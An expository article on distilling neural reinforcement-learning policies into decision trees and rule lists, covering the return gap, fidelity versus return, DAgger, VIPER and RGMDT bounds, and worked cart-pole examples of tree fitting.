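# How much return is lost when neural reinforcement learning agents are distilled into decision trees and rule lists

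## Neural policies, decision trees and the return gap

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that earns more. Most current work uses a neural network, which is a function with thousands or millions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell by reading the weights what the network will do in a given situation.

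One remedy is to copy the trained network into a simpler model, a process called distillation or extraction. The network is the teacher and the simpler model is the student. The student can be a decision tree, which a person can follow by hand because it asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about the situation and ends in an action. It can also be a rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules. The student usually earns less reward than the teacher, and the difference is the return gap.

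### States, actions and returns

Cart-pole is the standard first example. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller moves the cart to keep the pole upright. In the version described on the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test tasks, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the highest possible total reward is 500.

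A policy is a rule that maps the observed state to an action. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over many episodes because the starting state varies at random. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, define the return of a policy π as the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

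Here rₜ is the reward at step t, which equals R(s,a) if the policy takes action a in state s at that step, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Lower values of γ make later rewards count for less. Training algorithms often set γ slightly below 1, but published scores are normally plain sums of rewards (γ = 1), which is why a perfect cart-pole score is 500.

The action value Q(s,a) is the return that follows from taking action a in state s and obeying the policy from then on:

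$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

where s′ is the next state and V is the return the policy expects from there. Suppose a perfect cart-pole teacher has reached step 100 with the pole upright. One push in the wrong direction hardly matters, since the teacher corrects it a moment later, and both actions are worth about 400. Now suppose the pole leans right, just inside the 12-degree limit, and only a push to the right can save it. That push is still worth about 400. A push to the left is worth 1, the reward for the final step. Q therefore measures what a mistake costs, which a bare record of the teacher's choices cannot. VIPER, the extraction method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, uses Q for this purpose.

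### A small tree for cart-pole

The tree below has made-up thresholds but sensible logic. It pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans, unless the pole is already swinging back fast. Angles are in radians, and positive values point right.

```
Is the pole angle above 0?
  no:   Is the angular velocity above 0.3?
          no:   push left
          yes:  push right
  yes:  Is the angular velocity above -0.3?
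          no:   push left
          yes:  push right
```

Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* includes a sample starting state with position 0.0123, velocity −0.0099, angle 0.0235 and angular velocity 0.0146. The angle is above 0, so the path takes the "yes" branch. The angular velocity is above −0.3, so the path ends at "push right". After one step the state changes, and the tracing starts again from the top. The tree doesn't test the cart's position or velocity, so nothing in it stops the cart from drifting off the track. A better tree would have to test them too.

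The first test is the root, and the endpoints, which hold actions, are the leaves. Depth is the largest number of tests on any path from root to leaf. This tree has depth 2, four leaves and seven nodes in all. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, and a full one has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes. Some papers count nodes and others count leaves, so it helps to know that a tree of yes-or-no tests with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves.

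Each test above is axis-aligned, meaning it compares one state feature with a threshold. An oblique test compares a weighted combination of features with a threshold, for example whether the angle plus 0.2 times the angular velocity is above 0. This test draws a slanted boundary, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate in steps. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) builds its policies from oblique tests and measures complexity by depth alone. But a weighted sum is harder to understand than a single comparison. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) treats such sums as an obstacle to interpretability and converts them into tests on single features.

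### Checking, editing and reading

An axis-aligned tree divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each, which makes it well suited to analysis by a solver, a program that decides whether a set of inequalities has a solution. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong perfectly, then computed how far they could disturb a state before the tree's action changed. For each leaf with a different action, they solved a small optimisation problem to find the nearest state that reaches that leaf, then took the shortest of these distances. This took just under 3 seconds for each of five states. On a neural Pong policy, a specialised verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and reached a one-hour limit on the fifth.

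Researchers can also repair a tree by hand by adding a test, whereas a network has no comparable place for a correction. For a simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree and used a solver to try to prove that it never misses the ball. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts close to the side of the screen and the paddle jitters back and forth and misses it. They located a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action, added one test at the top to override it, and reran the proof, which succeeded.

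A tree must be smaller for a person to understand it than for a solver to process it. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves. A solver works through the leaves one at a time, so it can easily handle a tree of 1,000 nodes. A person could trace a single decision through such a tree, but could not keep hundreds of leaves in mind and describe what the policy does as a whole.

A model is usually called simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time, as Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton also noted that for trees this can refer to the size of the whole tree or the length of one path, and that the number of nodes can grow much faster than the path length. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025)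 wrote policies as plain Python code to measure both. They used the time to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of simulating a decision, and the size of the code as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees computed actions faster than neural networks, but small networks sometimes had smaller code.

Experiments with people support the preference for trees, within limits. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of small classifiers by hand and analysed the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and reported doing their best. Of these, 717 got the decision tree right and 556 got the neural network right, compared with about 465 expected from guessing. Nearly a quarter failed on the tree, and accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The classifiers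 were trained on synthetic data, not on a control task. Silva and colleagues tested cart-pole policies, but with only 15 participants. Those participants rated a tree and a rule list as more usable than a network and worked through them faster, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable.

A reader can also trace a path through a tree without understanding it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a policy for the game Ms. Pac-Man into a tree whose inputs are 16 features from a neural image encoder. In their worked example, feature 13 (6.81) exceeds 0.81, feature 7 (0.00) does not exceed 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) does not exceed 20.08, so the path ends at action 7. These steps are easy to follow, but they don't show what feature 13 stands for on the screen.

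None of these studies sets a size at which a tree stops being readable, and Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective. Here, a tree counts as readable if it has at most about 64 leaves, which means depth 6 and 127 nodes if the tree is full. The exact number is a working convention and isn't based on an experiment. Every path in a full tree of this size has six questions, though a lopsided tree with 64 leaves can have much longer paths. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, also use leaf count as a proxy for readability, but acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure features.

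### Measuring the gap

The return gap is the teacher's return minus the student's return on the same task. Its size depends on the task's scoring, since a Pong match runs from −21 to 21 while a good score on a simulated robot is in the thousands. The normalised return gap removes the scale by dividing by the distance between the teacher and a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{normalised return gap}=\frac{J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})}{J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{random})}$$

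If a cart-pole teacher scores 500, a tree scores 440 and a random policy scores 20, the gap is 60 and the teacher's advantage over the random policy is 480. The tree has lost 60/480, or 12.5%, of that advantage. A loss of 0% means the tree matches its teacher, and 100% means it does no better than the random policy. The loss is negative when the tree outscores its teacher, which sometimes happens.

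A plain percentage of the teacher's return would give 12% here, almost the same figure. It fails when returns are negative. On Pendulum, where the policy swings a pendulum up and holds it there, each step costs a penalty,

$$r=-\left(\theta^2+0.1\,\dot\theta^2+0.001\,\text{torque}^2\right)$$

with θ the angle from upright and θ̇ the angular velocity, so the best conceivable return is 0. Ringer and Tokic report −174 for their teacher and −207 for the tree. The tree is worse by 33 points, yet it earns "119%" of the teacher's return. If a random policy scored −1,200, a round figure for illustration, the normalised gap would be 33/1,026, or about 3%. Even that small loss is uncertain, since the reported spreads are 107 for the teacher and 212 for the tree.

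Percentages of the teacher's return are even harder to interpret when returns can change sign. On lunar lander, Qian and colleagues list students at −258%, −1,471% and 198% of their teachers' returns. The second figure means that the student's return had the opposite sign and was nearly fifteen times as large, which doesn't show how much of the teacher's skill the student kept. Normalised returns are also unreliable when the teacher barely beats random play, because the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

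### Two parts of the gap

A tree can fall short for two different reasons. Perhaps no tree of that size can do the job, or perhaps a good one exists and the extraction method missed it. With 𝒯ₖ as the set of all trees with at most k leaves, the gap of a student from that set splits exactly:

$$\underbrace{J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})}_{\text{return gap}}=\underbrace{J(\text{teacher})-\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{T}_k}J(\pi)}_{\text{representation gap}}+\underbrace{\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{T}_k}J(\pi)-J(\text{student})}_{\text{extraction gap}}$$

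If the best tree of the permitted size scored 480 in the cart-pole example, the loss of 60 would consist of a representation gap of 20 and an extraction gap of 40. Allowing more leaves can shrink the representation gap but never widen it. Reducing the extraction gap requires a better extraction method. The extraction gap is never negative, because no student can outscore the best tree of the permitted size.

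The extraction gap arises partly because imitating the teacher and maximizing reward are different objectives. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) found that in Frozen Lake, a grid-world task, VIPER used up leaves on a part of the grid that the teacher often visits but the small tree never reaches. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting difference an imitation gap.

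Computing the best tree exactly is feasible only for small problems. Xiong and colleagues put the limit of Vos and Verwer's solver at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states. On larger tasks, the two parts of the return gap can still be bounded. If any other tree of the same size scores higher, the extraction gap is at least the difference between the two scores. For example, on a cart-pole variant with a maximum score of 200, Bastani and colleagues obtained the full score with a tree of one test and two leaves. Any loss by a larger tree on that variant therefore comes from the extraction.

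### The test tasks

Most of the evidence comes from three families of tasks. The first is classic control, which consists of small physics problems such as cart-pole, Pendulum and lunar lander. The second is Atari games, usually in an object-centred version where the policy receives the coordinates of the ball, paddles or enemies instead of the screen image. This is because a test on a single pixel would mean little to a reader. The third is robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where the policy sets the torque at every joint. Kohler and colleagues' 2025 comparison used the following versions of these tasks.

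| Task | Family | State features | Output at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Classic control | 4 | one of 2 actions |
| Mountain car | Classic control | 2 | one of 3 actions |
| Acrobot | Classic control | 6 | one of 3 actions |
| Lunar lander | Classic control | 8 | one of 4 actions, or 2 numbers in the continuous version |
| Pendulum | Classic control | 3 | 1 number |
| Bipedal walker | Classic control | 24 | 4 numbers |
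| Pong | Atari, objects | 20 | one of 6 actions |
| Space Invaders | Atari, objects | 188 | one of 6 actions |
| Seaquest | Atari, objects | 180 | one of 18 actions |
| Breakout | Atari, objects | 452 | one of 4 actions |
| Swimmer | MuJoCo | 8 | 2 numbers |
| Hopper | MuJoCo | 11 | 3 numbers |
| Half-cheetah | MuJoCo | 17 | 6 numbers |
| Walker2d | MuJoCo | 17 | 6 numbers |

Bastani and colleagues described Pong with 7 features and 3 actions, while the version in the table has 20 features and 6 actions, so tree sizes from the two studies are not directly comparable.

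The last column mixes two kinds of output. In Seaquest, the policy picks one of 18 actions, so a leaf needs to hold only one label. A half-cheetah policy must set six torques at once, and each can take any value in a range. A policy's action dimension is the number of values it must output at each step, which is 1 for Seaquest and 6 for half-cheetah.

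## How wrong actions turn into lost return

A tree copied from a neural network picks a different action from its teacher in some states. The tree's fidelity is the share of states in which the two agree, and most extraction methods train the tree to increase it. Two trees with the same fidelity can have different return gaps, because some wrong actions reduce the return by almost nothing and others end the episode. A short identity gives the return lost through each wrong action and shows how these losses add up.

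### The return gap as a sum of losses

Assume that an episode lasts at most T steps and that later rewards count in full (γ = 1). Let V*ₜ(s) and Q*ₜ(s,a) be the teacher's expected return and action value, as defined earlier, counted from step t onwards. When a student π acts in state s, the value lost is

$$\ell_t(s,\pi)=V^*_t(s)-Q^*_t(s,\pi(s))$$

This is zero wherever the student agrees with the teacher. Bastani and colleagues proved that these losses, added up over the student's own episode, equal the whole return gap:

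$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\text{student}}\left[\ell_t(s_t,\pi)\right]=T\,\ell(\pi)$$

Here ℓ(π) is the average loss per step over the states the student visits. Bastani and colleagues' lemma has the two J terms the other way round because they use J for a cost, the negative of the return. Their appendix also misprints Tℓ(π) as T⁻¹ℓ(π).

The proof takes a few lines. Q*ₜ for the student's action is the reward rₜ at that step plus the teacher's expected return from the next state. Substituting this into the sum gives

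$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_t(s_t)-r_t-V^*_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\right]=V^*_0(s_0)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t\right]$$

Each V* term cancels with the one from the following step, and the last term is zero because no reward follows the end of the episode. This leaves the teacher's return minus the student's.

To check this on cart-pole, suppose a student copies a perfect teacher for 100 steps and then makes the fatal push from the earlier example, which is worth 1 where the correct push is worth 400. The loss of 399 matches the gap between the student's final score of 101 and the teacher's 500. Averaged over the 500 possible steps, this single mistake loses about 0.8 points per step.

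The expectation in the identity is taken over the states the student visits. A student can therefore agree with its teacher in almost all the states the teacher visits and still lose a lot of return, if one wrong action takes it to states the teacher never visits. The action values are the teacher's, so anyone with the teacher's trained Q-function can estimate how much return a wrong action loses without running the student to the end of the episode. The losses can also be negative. If the teacher isn't optimal, the student may happen to choose better actions, and with enough of them it can outscore its teacher.

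### When fidelity ranks two students the wrong way round

Bastani and colleagues built a small task in which the student with higher fidelity performs far worse. The states form a corridor numbered from −k to k, and the agent starts in the middle. With k = 9, the episode limit is 30 steps. A reward of 30 lies just below state −8, so the teacher walks left to that state and then steps down. The right end of the corridor has a slightly smaller reward, say 29.5, and the left end has none.

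A student that always goes left passes through ten states and agrees with the teacher in nine of them, but it misses the turn at state −8 and earns 0. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher in nine of its ten states but earns 29.5.

The reversal occurs because the two students' wrong actions lose different amounts of return. Each step to the right is "wrong", but the student can still turn round and collect the 30 until the final step, into state 9, which gives up the larger reward and loses 0.5 points. The student that goes left loses all 30 points in a single step. Lengthening the corridor would bring its fidelity arbitrarily close to 100%, but its return would still be 0.

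### Bounds on the gap

The simplest way to train a student is to record the teacher's episodes and fit the student to the recorded actions, which is called behavioural cloning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the standard guarantee for this method. If the student disagrees with the teacher with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over an episode of T steps the student's expected total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the student has T chances to make a mistake, and after a mistake it may enter states that the training data never covered and do badly for the rest of the episode.

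Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example of this quadratic growth, in which each prediction depends on the one before, so errors carry forward. With a 1% error rate on correct inputs, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100, compared with one if errors were independent.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is their remedy. The student acts, the teacher supplies the correct action for every state the student reached, and the student trains again on all the data so far. The error ε now refers to the student's own states. Let u be the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause there. By the identity, a step on which the two agree contributes nothing and a step on which they disagree contributes at most u, so

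$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})\le u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

The value of u depends on the task. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the gap grows only in proportion to T. But in some states, which Bastani and colleagues call critical states, a single wrong action forfeits all later reward. Examples are a cart-pole state with the pole close to its limit and the last state from which a walking robot can avoid a fall. In tasks with critical states, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

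Q-DAgger, the variant that Bastani and colleagues proposed, weights each disagreement by how much is at stake in that state:

$$w_t(s)=V^*_t(s)-\min_a Q^*_t(s,a)$$

The weight is the value lost by taking the worst available action. If ε is redefined as the average of this weight times the disagreement, the bound is Tε. The table below compares the three guarantees, leaving out small additive terms.

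| Method | States on which ε is measured | What ε counts | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | the teacher's | disagreements | T²ε |
| DAgger | the student's | disagreements | uTε |
| Q-DAgger | the student's | disagreements times the value at stake | Tε |

The Q-DAgger bound includes the factor u in ε, so u matters only if the student errs in critical states. Suppose a cart-pole student disagrees with its teacher on 1% of 500 steps, and the worst action loses 2 points in an ordinary state and 400 in a critical one. The DAgger bound is 400 × 500 × 0.01 = 2,000 points, which is four times the maximum score and so does not limit the loss. The Q-DAgger bound is about 30 points if one disagreement in a hundred falls in a critical state, and 10 if none does.

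The weight still overstates the loss when there are more than two actions, because a student that picks the second-best action is penalized as if it had picked the worst. The theorem also requires a very large number of training rounds, which grows with the square of both T and the largest possible loss. The cart-pole example would need tens of billions of rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while Bastani and colleagues used 80 for Atari Pong.

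Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment suggests that the weighting still helps. They extracted trees with VIPER, which applies the Q-DAgger weights when it samples the training data, and with plain DAgger, which treats all disagreements alike. The smallest tree that scored 20 out of 21 had 127 nodes with VIPER and 3,459 with DAgger. For a perfect 21, the sizes were 769 and 7,967. A small tree can't copy everything, so it matters a great deal which errors it makes, and Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's accuracy in critical states is the likely reason its trees can be smaller.

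### Why the guarantees do not cover the tree algorithm

The number of leaves affects these bounds only through ε. On a fixed collection of states, the best tree with 64 leaves makes no more errors than the best tree with 32, so extra leaves can lower ε. The bounds do not determine how fast ε falls as leaves are added. That depends on how complicated the teacher's decisions are and on whether tests on the available features can reproduce them.

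A second difficulty is that ε in the DAgger and Q-DAgger theorems is the error of the best policy in the whole class, for example the best tree with at most 64 leaves, on the states collected during training. The proof has to show that the training procedure finds a policy about that good. It treats training as a series of rounds in which the learner commits to a policy, and the states that policy reaches then determine its loss. If the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, then at least one policy in the series must do nearly as well on the states it visits itself.

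Ross and colleagues obtain the no-regret property from known results for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped functions of the policy's parameters with a single lowest point. Trees don't have such losses, because moving a threshold changes nothing until it crosses a training example, and then the prediction for that example flips. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning algorithm gives trees the guarantee DAgger needs. They train VIPER's trees with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one split at a time, and describe this step as a heuristic.

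Neither the identity nor the inequality with u requires convexity, and both hold for any finished tree. A researcher can run the tree, compare its actions with the teacher's and bound the gap from the measured errors. But the theory doesn't guarantee before training that the procedure will find a tree with a small gap when one exists, so it gives no bound on the extraction gap for trees grown this way.

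### A bound that includes tree size

In *RGMDT*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) try to include tree size in the bound on lost return. A leaf gives the same action to every observation that reaches it. For each observation, they list the teacher's action values as a vector, such as (400, 1) for a cart-pole state in which only the first action is safe. If all the vectors in a leaf point in the same direction, one action is best for every observation in the leaf, and no return is lost there. If the directions differ, some observations may get the wrong action.

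They measure the difference in direction by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Their ε is the average cosine distance between an observation's vector and the mean vector of its group. For a single agent, the theorem states

$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{tree})\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\;Q_{\max}\right)$$

where L is the maximum number of leaves and Q_max is the length of the longest action-value vector. With n agents, the right-hand side is n times as large.

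The square root of ε comes from the angle between a vector and its group's mean. When their cosine distance is ε, the sine of that angle is at most √(2ε), and the part of the vector perpendicular to the mean has length proportional to the sine. Only this perpendicular part can make the group's shared action a bad choice.

The logarithm is harder to justify. Chen and colleagues derive a bound of order √ε·Q_max for one round of splitting, then divide ε by the number of rounds without showing why more rounds should have that effect. Even if the logarithm is correct, it shrinks the bound slowly. With ε fixed, going from 15 leaves to 1,023 raises the denominator from 3 to 9, which divides the bound by only √3, or about 1.7. Any larger improvement has to come from a smaller ε.

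The paper also contains three versions of the formula, which disagree about the effect of L.

| Place in the paper | Expression inside O(·) | Effect of going from 15 to 1,023 leaves at fixed ε |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem, one agent | √(ε/(log₂(L+1) − 1)) · Q_max | 1.7 times smaller |
| End of the appendix proof | √ε · Q_max / (log₂L + 1) | 2.2 times smaller |
| Evaluation section, n agents | √((log₂L + 1) · ε · n · Q_max) | 1.5 times larger |

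Another problem is that the theorem's formula gives a much tighter bound for the most unbalanced tree than for a balanced one, even though Chen and colleagues call the most unbalanced tree the worst case. They put its number of rounds at L − 1, and substituting that into the formula divides ε by L − 1. There is also some doubt about what L counts, because log₂(L+1) − 1 is the depth of a full tree with L nodes in total, whereas a full tree with L leaves has depth log₂L.

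Chen and colleagues define J as the average reward per step, so their theorem bounds the loss per step, and the gap over an episode of T steps is T times larger. Q_max is on the scale of a whole episode's return, which grows with T on a task like cart-pole, so the bound on the episode's gap there grows roughly as T²√ε. The bound for behavioural cloning also grows quadratically with T, and for small ε the square root makes Chen and colleagues' bound looser.

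A supporting lemma wrongly states that cosine distance turns the observations into a metric space. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance violates this for vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, where the direct distance from the first to the last is 1 but the detour through the second is only about 0.59. The appendix includes the caveat that the triangle inequality "may not strictly apply" and offers pseudometric space as an alternative name, but a pseudometric must satisfy the inequality too. The mistake doesn't affect the √ε part of the bound, because that argument uses angles to the group's mean and never adds up distances.

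Finally, the theorem does not fully cover the algorithm. A neural network first assigns observations to groups, and a tree then learns to reproduce those groups with oblique tests. If the tree puts an observation in the wrong group, the ε of the network's groups no longer describes the tree.

### RGMDT in experiments

A weak bound can still lead to a good algorithm. Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using recorded data from the D4RL collection. They compared it with CART and with random forests and extra trees, which both combine many trees. The table gives the mean return and the reported spread.

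| Method | 80,000 samples, 40 nodes | 80,000 samples, 64 nodes | 800,000 samples, 40 nodes | 800,000 samples, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGMDT | 567 ± 160 | 777 ± 150 | 467 ± 135 | 459 ± 98 |
| CART | 443 ± 153 | 449 ± 154 | 458 ± 131 | 461 ± 90 |
| Random forest | 346 ± 178 | 453 ± 135 | 456 ± 124 | 490 ± 72 |
| Extra trees | 197 ± 148 | 449 ± 119 | 441 ± 138 | 452 ± 83 |

If the node counts include every test and leaf, these trees have about 20 and 32 leaves, which is small enough to read easily. With 80,000 samples and 64 nodes, RGMDT earned 73% more than CART. With ten times as much data, the advantage disappeared and RGMDT's return fell from 777 to 459. Chen and colleagues present the small-sample result as a strength of their compact representation, but they do not explain why the tree did so much worse with more data. They repeated their experiments only three to five times,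 and the results varied widely.

The bigger omission is that Chen and colleagues do not report the teacher's return on Hopper, so nobody can work out a return gap from this table. Support for the abstract's description of the returns as nearly optimal comes instead from the mazes, where they plotted the teacher alongside the trees. In the hardest single-agent maze, a 10-by-10 grid with two targets and two obstacles, RGMDT was the only method to complete the task with four leaves, and it came close to the teacher with more. As the number of leaves rose from 8 to 32, the gap and the average cosine distance both shrank. This agrees with the idea that mixed leaves reduce return, but it does not test the logarithm, since ε and L changed at the same time.

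Part of RGMDT's advantage may come from its oblique splits. In a multi-agent maze, the full method earned a mean reward of 42. When Chen and colleagues replaced the oblique splits with CART, the reward dropped to 26 and the agents failed the task. At equal node counts, RGMDT's splits are more expressive than CART's but somewhat harder to read.

### Fidelity and return in measured policies

If fidelity reliably predicted return, a designer could train until fidelity passed some threshold. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) reported in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees* that about 80% agreement with the network was enough for comparable performance on their test task. They compared ordinary "hard" trees with soft trees, whose tests give probabilities instead of yes or no.

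A later version of the study, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, omits the figure and reports different patterns on three tasks. On mountain car, the hard trees' agreement rose steadily with depth, and trees of depth 7 or more scored as well as the network or slightly better. On cart-pole, neither agreement nor score changed much with depth, and the soft trees showed no clear relation between the two. Car racing from screen images required much closer agreement. A hard tree needed depth 20 and more than 99% agreement to match a network trained on three tracks. Dahlin and colleagues also trained kernel machines, which classify a new image by its similarity to stored examples, and found them practically unusable at agreement of up to about 60%.

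These percentages measure different things. For mountain car and cart-pole, Dahlin and colleagues weighted every point on a regular grid over the state space equally. A competent policy rarely or never reaches many of those points, which they suggest as a reason for the loose relation on cart-pole. A tree with 80% agreement on the grid may agree far more or less often in the states it visits. For car racing, they used held-out frames from the network's own laps, which give little information about what happens after the tree drifts off the network's line. The identity instead needs the student's own states, with each disagreement weighted by the return it loses.

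Even large trees that rarely disagree with their networks can perform noticeably worse. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the policies of five simulated drones that exchange messages while hunting for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 leaves and agreed with its network in 97.9% of held-out cases. The trees captured all three targets within 200 steps with probability 43.8%, compared with 48.2% for the networks, a loss of about one success in eleven.

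The two success rates were calculated differently. Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes, but calculated the trees' rate from a probabilistic model that included some random actions and a simplified representation of the other drones. Removing the random actions changed the results for target capture and similar goals by less than 0.3 percentage points, so the random actions explain little of the difference between the two rates, and the simplified representation of the other drones may explain more.

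Safety suffered much less than performance. The collision probability was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks. This may be because few of their disagreements occurred where a wrong move could cause a crash. Only 7% were within two cells of another drone, while 68% occurred where coordination was difficult because a drone had at least three others within communication range.

Farooq and Iqbal also derived a worst-case limit from fidelity alone. The limit is the trees' collision probability plus the product of the number of steps and the disagreement rate, which amounts to the DAgger bound with u = 1. For 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, that product is 4.2. They point out that the limit is useless here because no probability can exceed 1, and they relied on simulation instead.

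The trees' fidelity depended heavily on the inputs as well as on tree size. Trees of depth 15 reached 78.2% with the drones' raw observations and 97.9% with 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With those features, increasing the depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the number of leaves, to about 4,200, but raised fidelity by 0.4 percentage points. Cutting the depth to 10, which still allows 1,024 leaves, lowered fidelity to 91.2%. At that rate, a drone would choose a different action from its network about 18 times in a 200-step episode, compared with about four times at depth 15.

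## Copying a neural agent into a tree with DAgger and VIPER

Behavioural cloning, DAgger and VIPER can all use the same algorithm, CART, to fit a tree. They differ in the data they give it.

### Fitting a tree to recorded actions

In behavioural cloning, CART (Classification and Regression Trees) receives only the states and actions from the teacher's own episodes. It starts with all the states in one group, tries every feature with every threshold between two neighbouring values, and keeps the test that leaves the actions in the two new groups least mixed. It repeats this on each group until every group contains a single action or the tree reaches its size limit. Each leaf takes the most common action among its states.

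The usual measure of how mixed a group is is the Gini index,

$$G=1-\sum_a p_a^2$$

where pₐ is the share of the group's states in which the teacher chose action a. G is 0 if the group contains only one action and 0.5 if two actions are equally common. To score a test, CART averages G over the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes.

Suppose the record contains just eight cart-pole states, with made-up values:

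| Pole angle | Angular velocity | Teacher's action |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.3 | left |
| −0.06 | −0.1 | left |
| −0.04 | 0.5 | right |
| −0.02 | −0.4 | left |
| 0.01 | −0.3 | left |
| 0.03 | 0.2 | right |
| 0.05 | −0.2 | right |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | right |

Each action occurs four times, so G starts at 0.5. Testing whether the angle is above 0 gives two groups with a 3-to-1 mixture, and the average falls to 0.375. A threshold of 0.02 works better. The three states above it all have the action "right" (G = 0), and the five below it have four "left" and one "right" (G = 0.32), so the average is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.2. The best test on angular velocity only reaches 0.33. CART therefore puts the angle test at the root, then separates the one remaining "right" with a test on angular velocity:

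```
Is the pole angle above 0.02?
  no:   Is the angular velocity above 0.4?
          no:   push left
          yes:  push right
  yes:  push right
```

Choosing the test that leaves the fewest errors works badly, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. Suppose a group has eight states labelled "left" and two labelled "right", and a test splits it into one group of five "left" and another of three "left" and two "right". Both new groups have a "left" majority, so the number of errors stays at two and the test appears useless. Yet it has isolated five states that need no further tests. The Gini index does reflect this progress, falling from 0.32 to 0.24.

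CART is greedy. It picks the best test at each node without considering later ones, so it can miss a smaller or more accurate tree whose first test looks unhelpful on its own.

### States the teacher never visits

The tree above matches the teacher in all eight recorded states, but it also assigns an action to every other state. If the angle is 0.04 and the pole is swinging left at 2 radians per second, the tree pushes right, while a competent teacher would push left to catch the pole. The record contains no such state to correct the tree, because a competent teacher rarely lets the pole swing that fast. A student can easily reach such a state after a few small mistakes.

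Li and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong in its standard form and in a version that collected states only from the teacher's games, with trees limited to a size of 80. The standard version scored a perfect 21.0 and the other scored −7.6, although Li and colleagues describe their fidelity as equivalent. Kohler and colleagues also found that cloning did worse than DAgger in their 2025 comparison of about 40,000 distilled policies.

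### The DAgger loop

With a tree as the student, DAgger runs as follows:

1. Run the teacher, store its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and store the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier ones.
5. Fit a new tree to the whole pool, and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, most implementations test all the trees and keep the one with the highest return, since the last tree isn't always the best.

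In the cart-pole example, suppose the first tree reaches the state with angle 0.04 and angular velocity −2. The teacher labels it "left", and CART fits a new tree to nine states. The angle test at 0.02 now gives an average Gini index of 0.34, while a test on angular velocity at −0.25 gives 0.30, the lowest available. The new tree is

```
Is the angular velocity above -0.25?
  no:   push left
  yes:  Is the pole angle above -0.05?
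          no:   push left
          yes:  push right
```

The refitted tree still has three leaves and matches all nine labels, but adding one state changed both tests. A method that only added branches to the first tree could not make such changes. Refitting from scratch also allows states the teacher would never reach to change the part of the tree that handles ordinary states. Li and colleagues regard this as a drawback when the tree is meant to explain the teacher.

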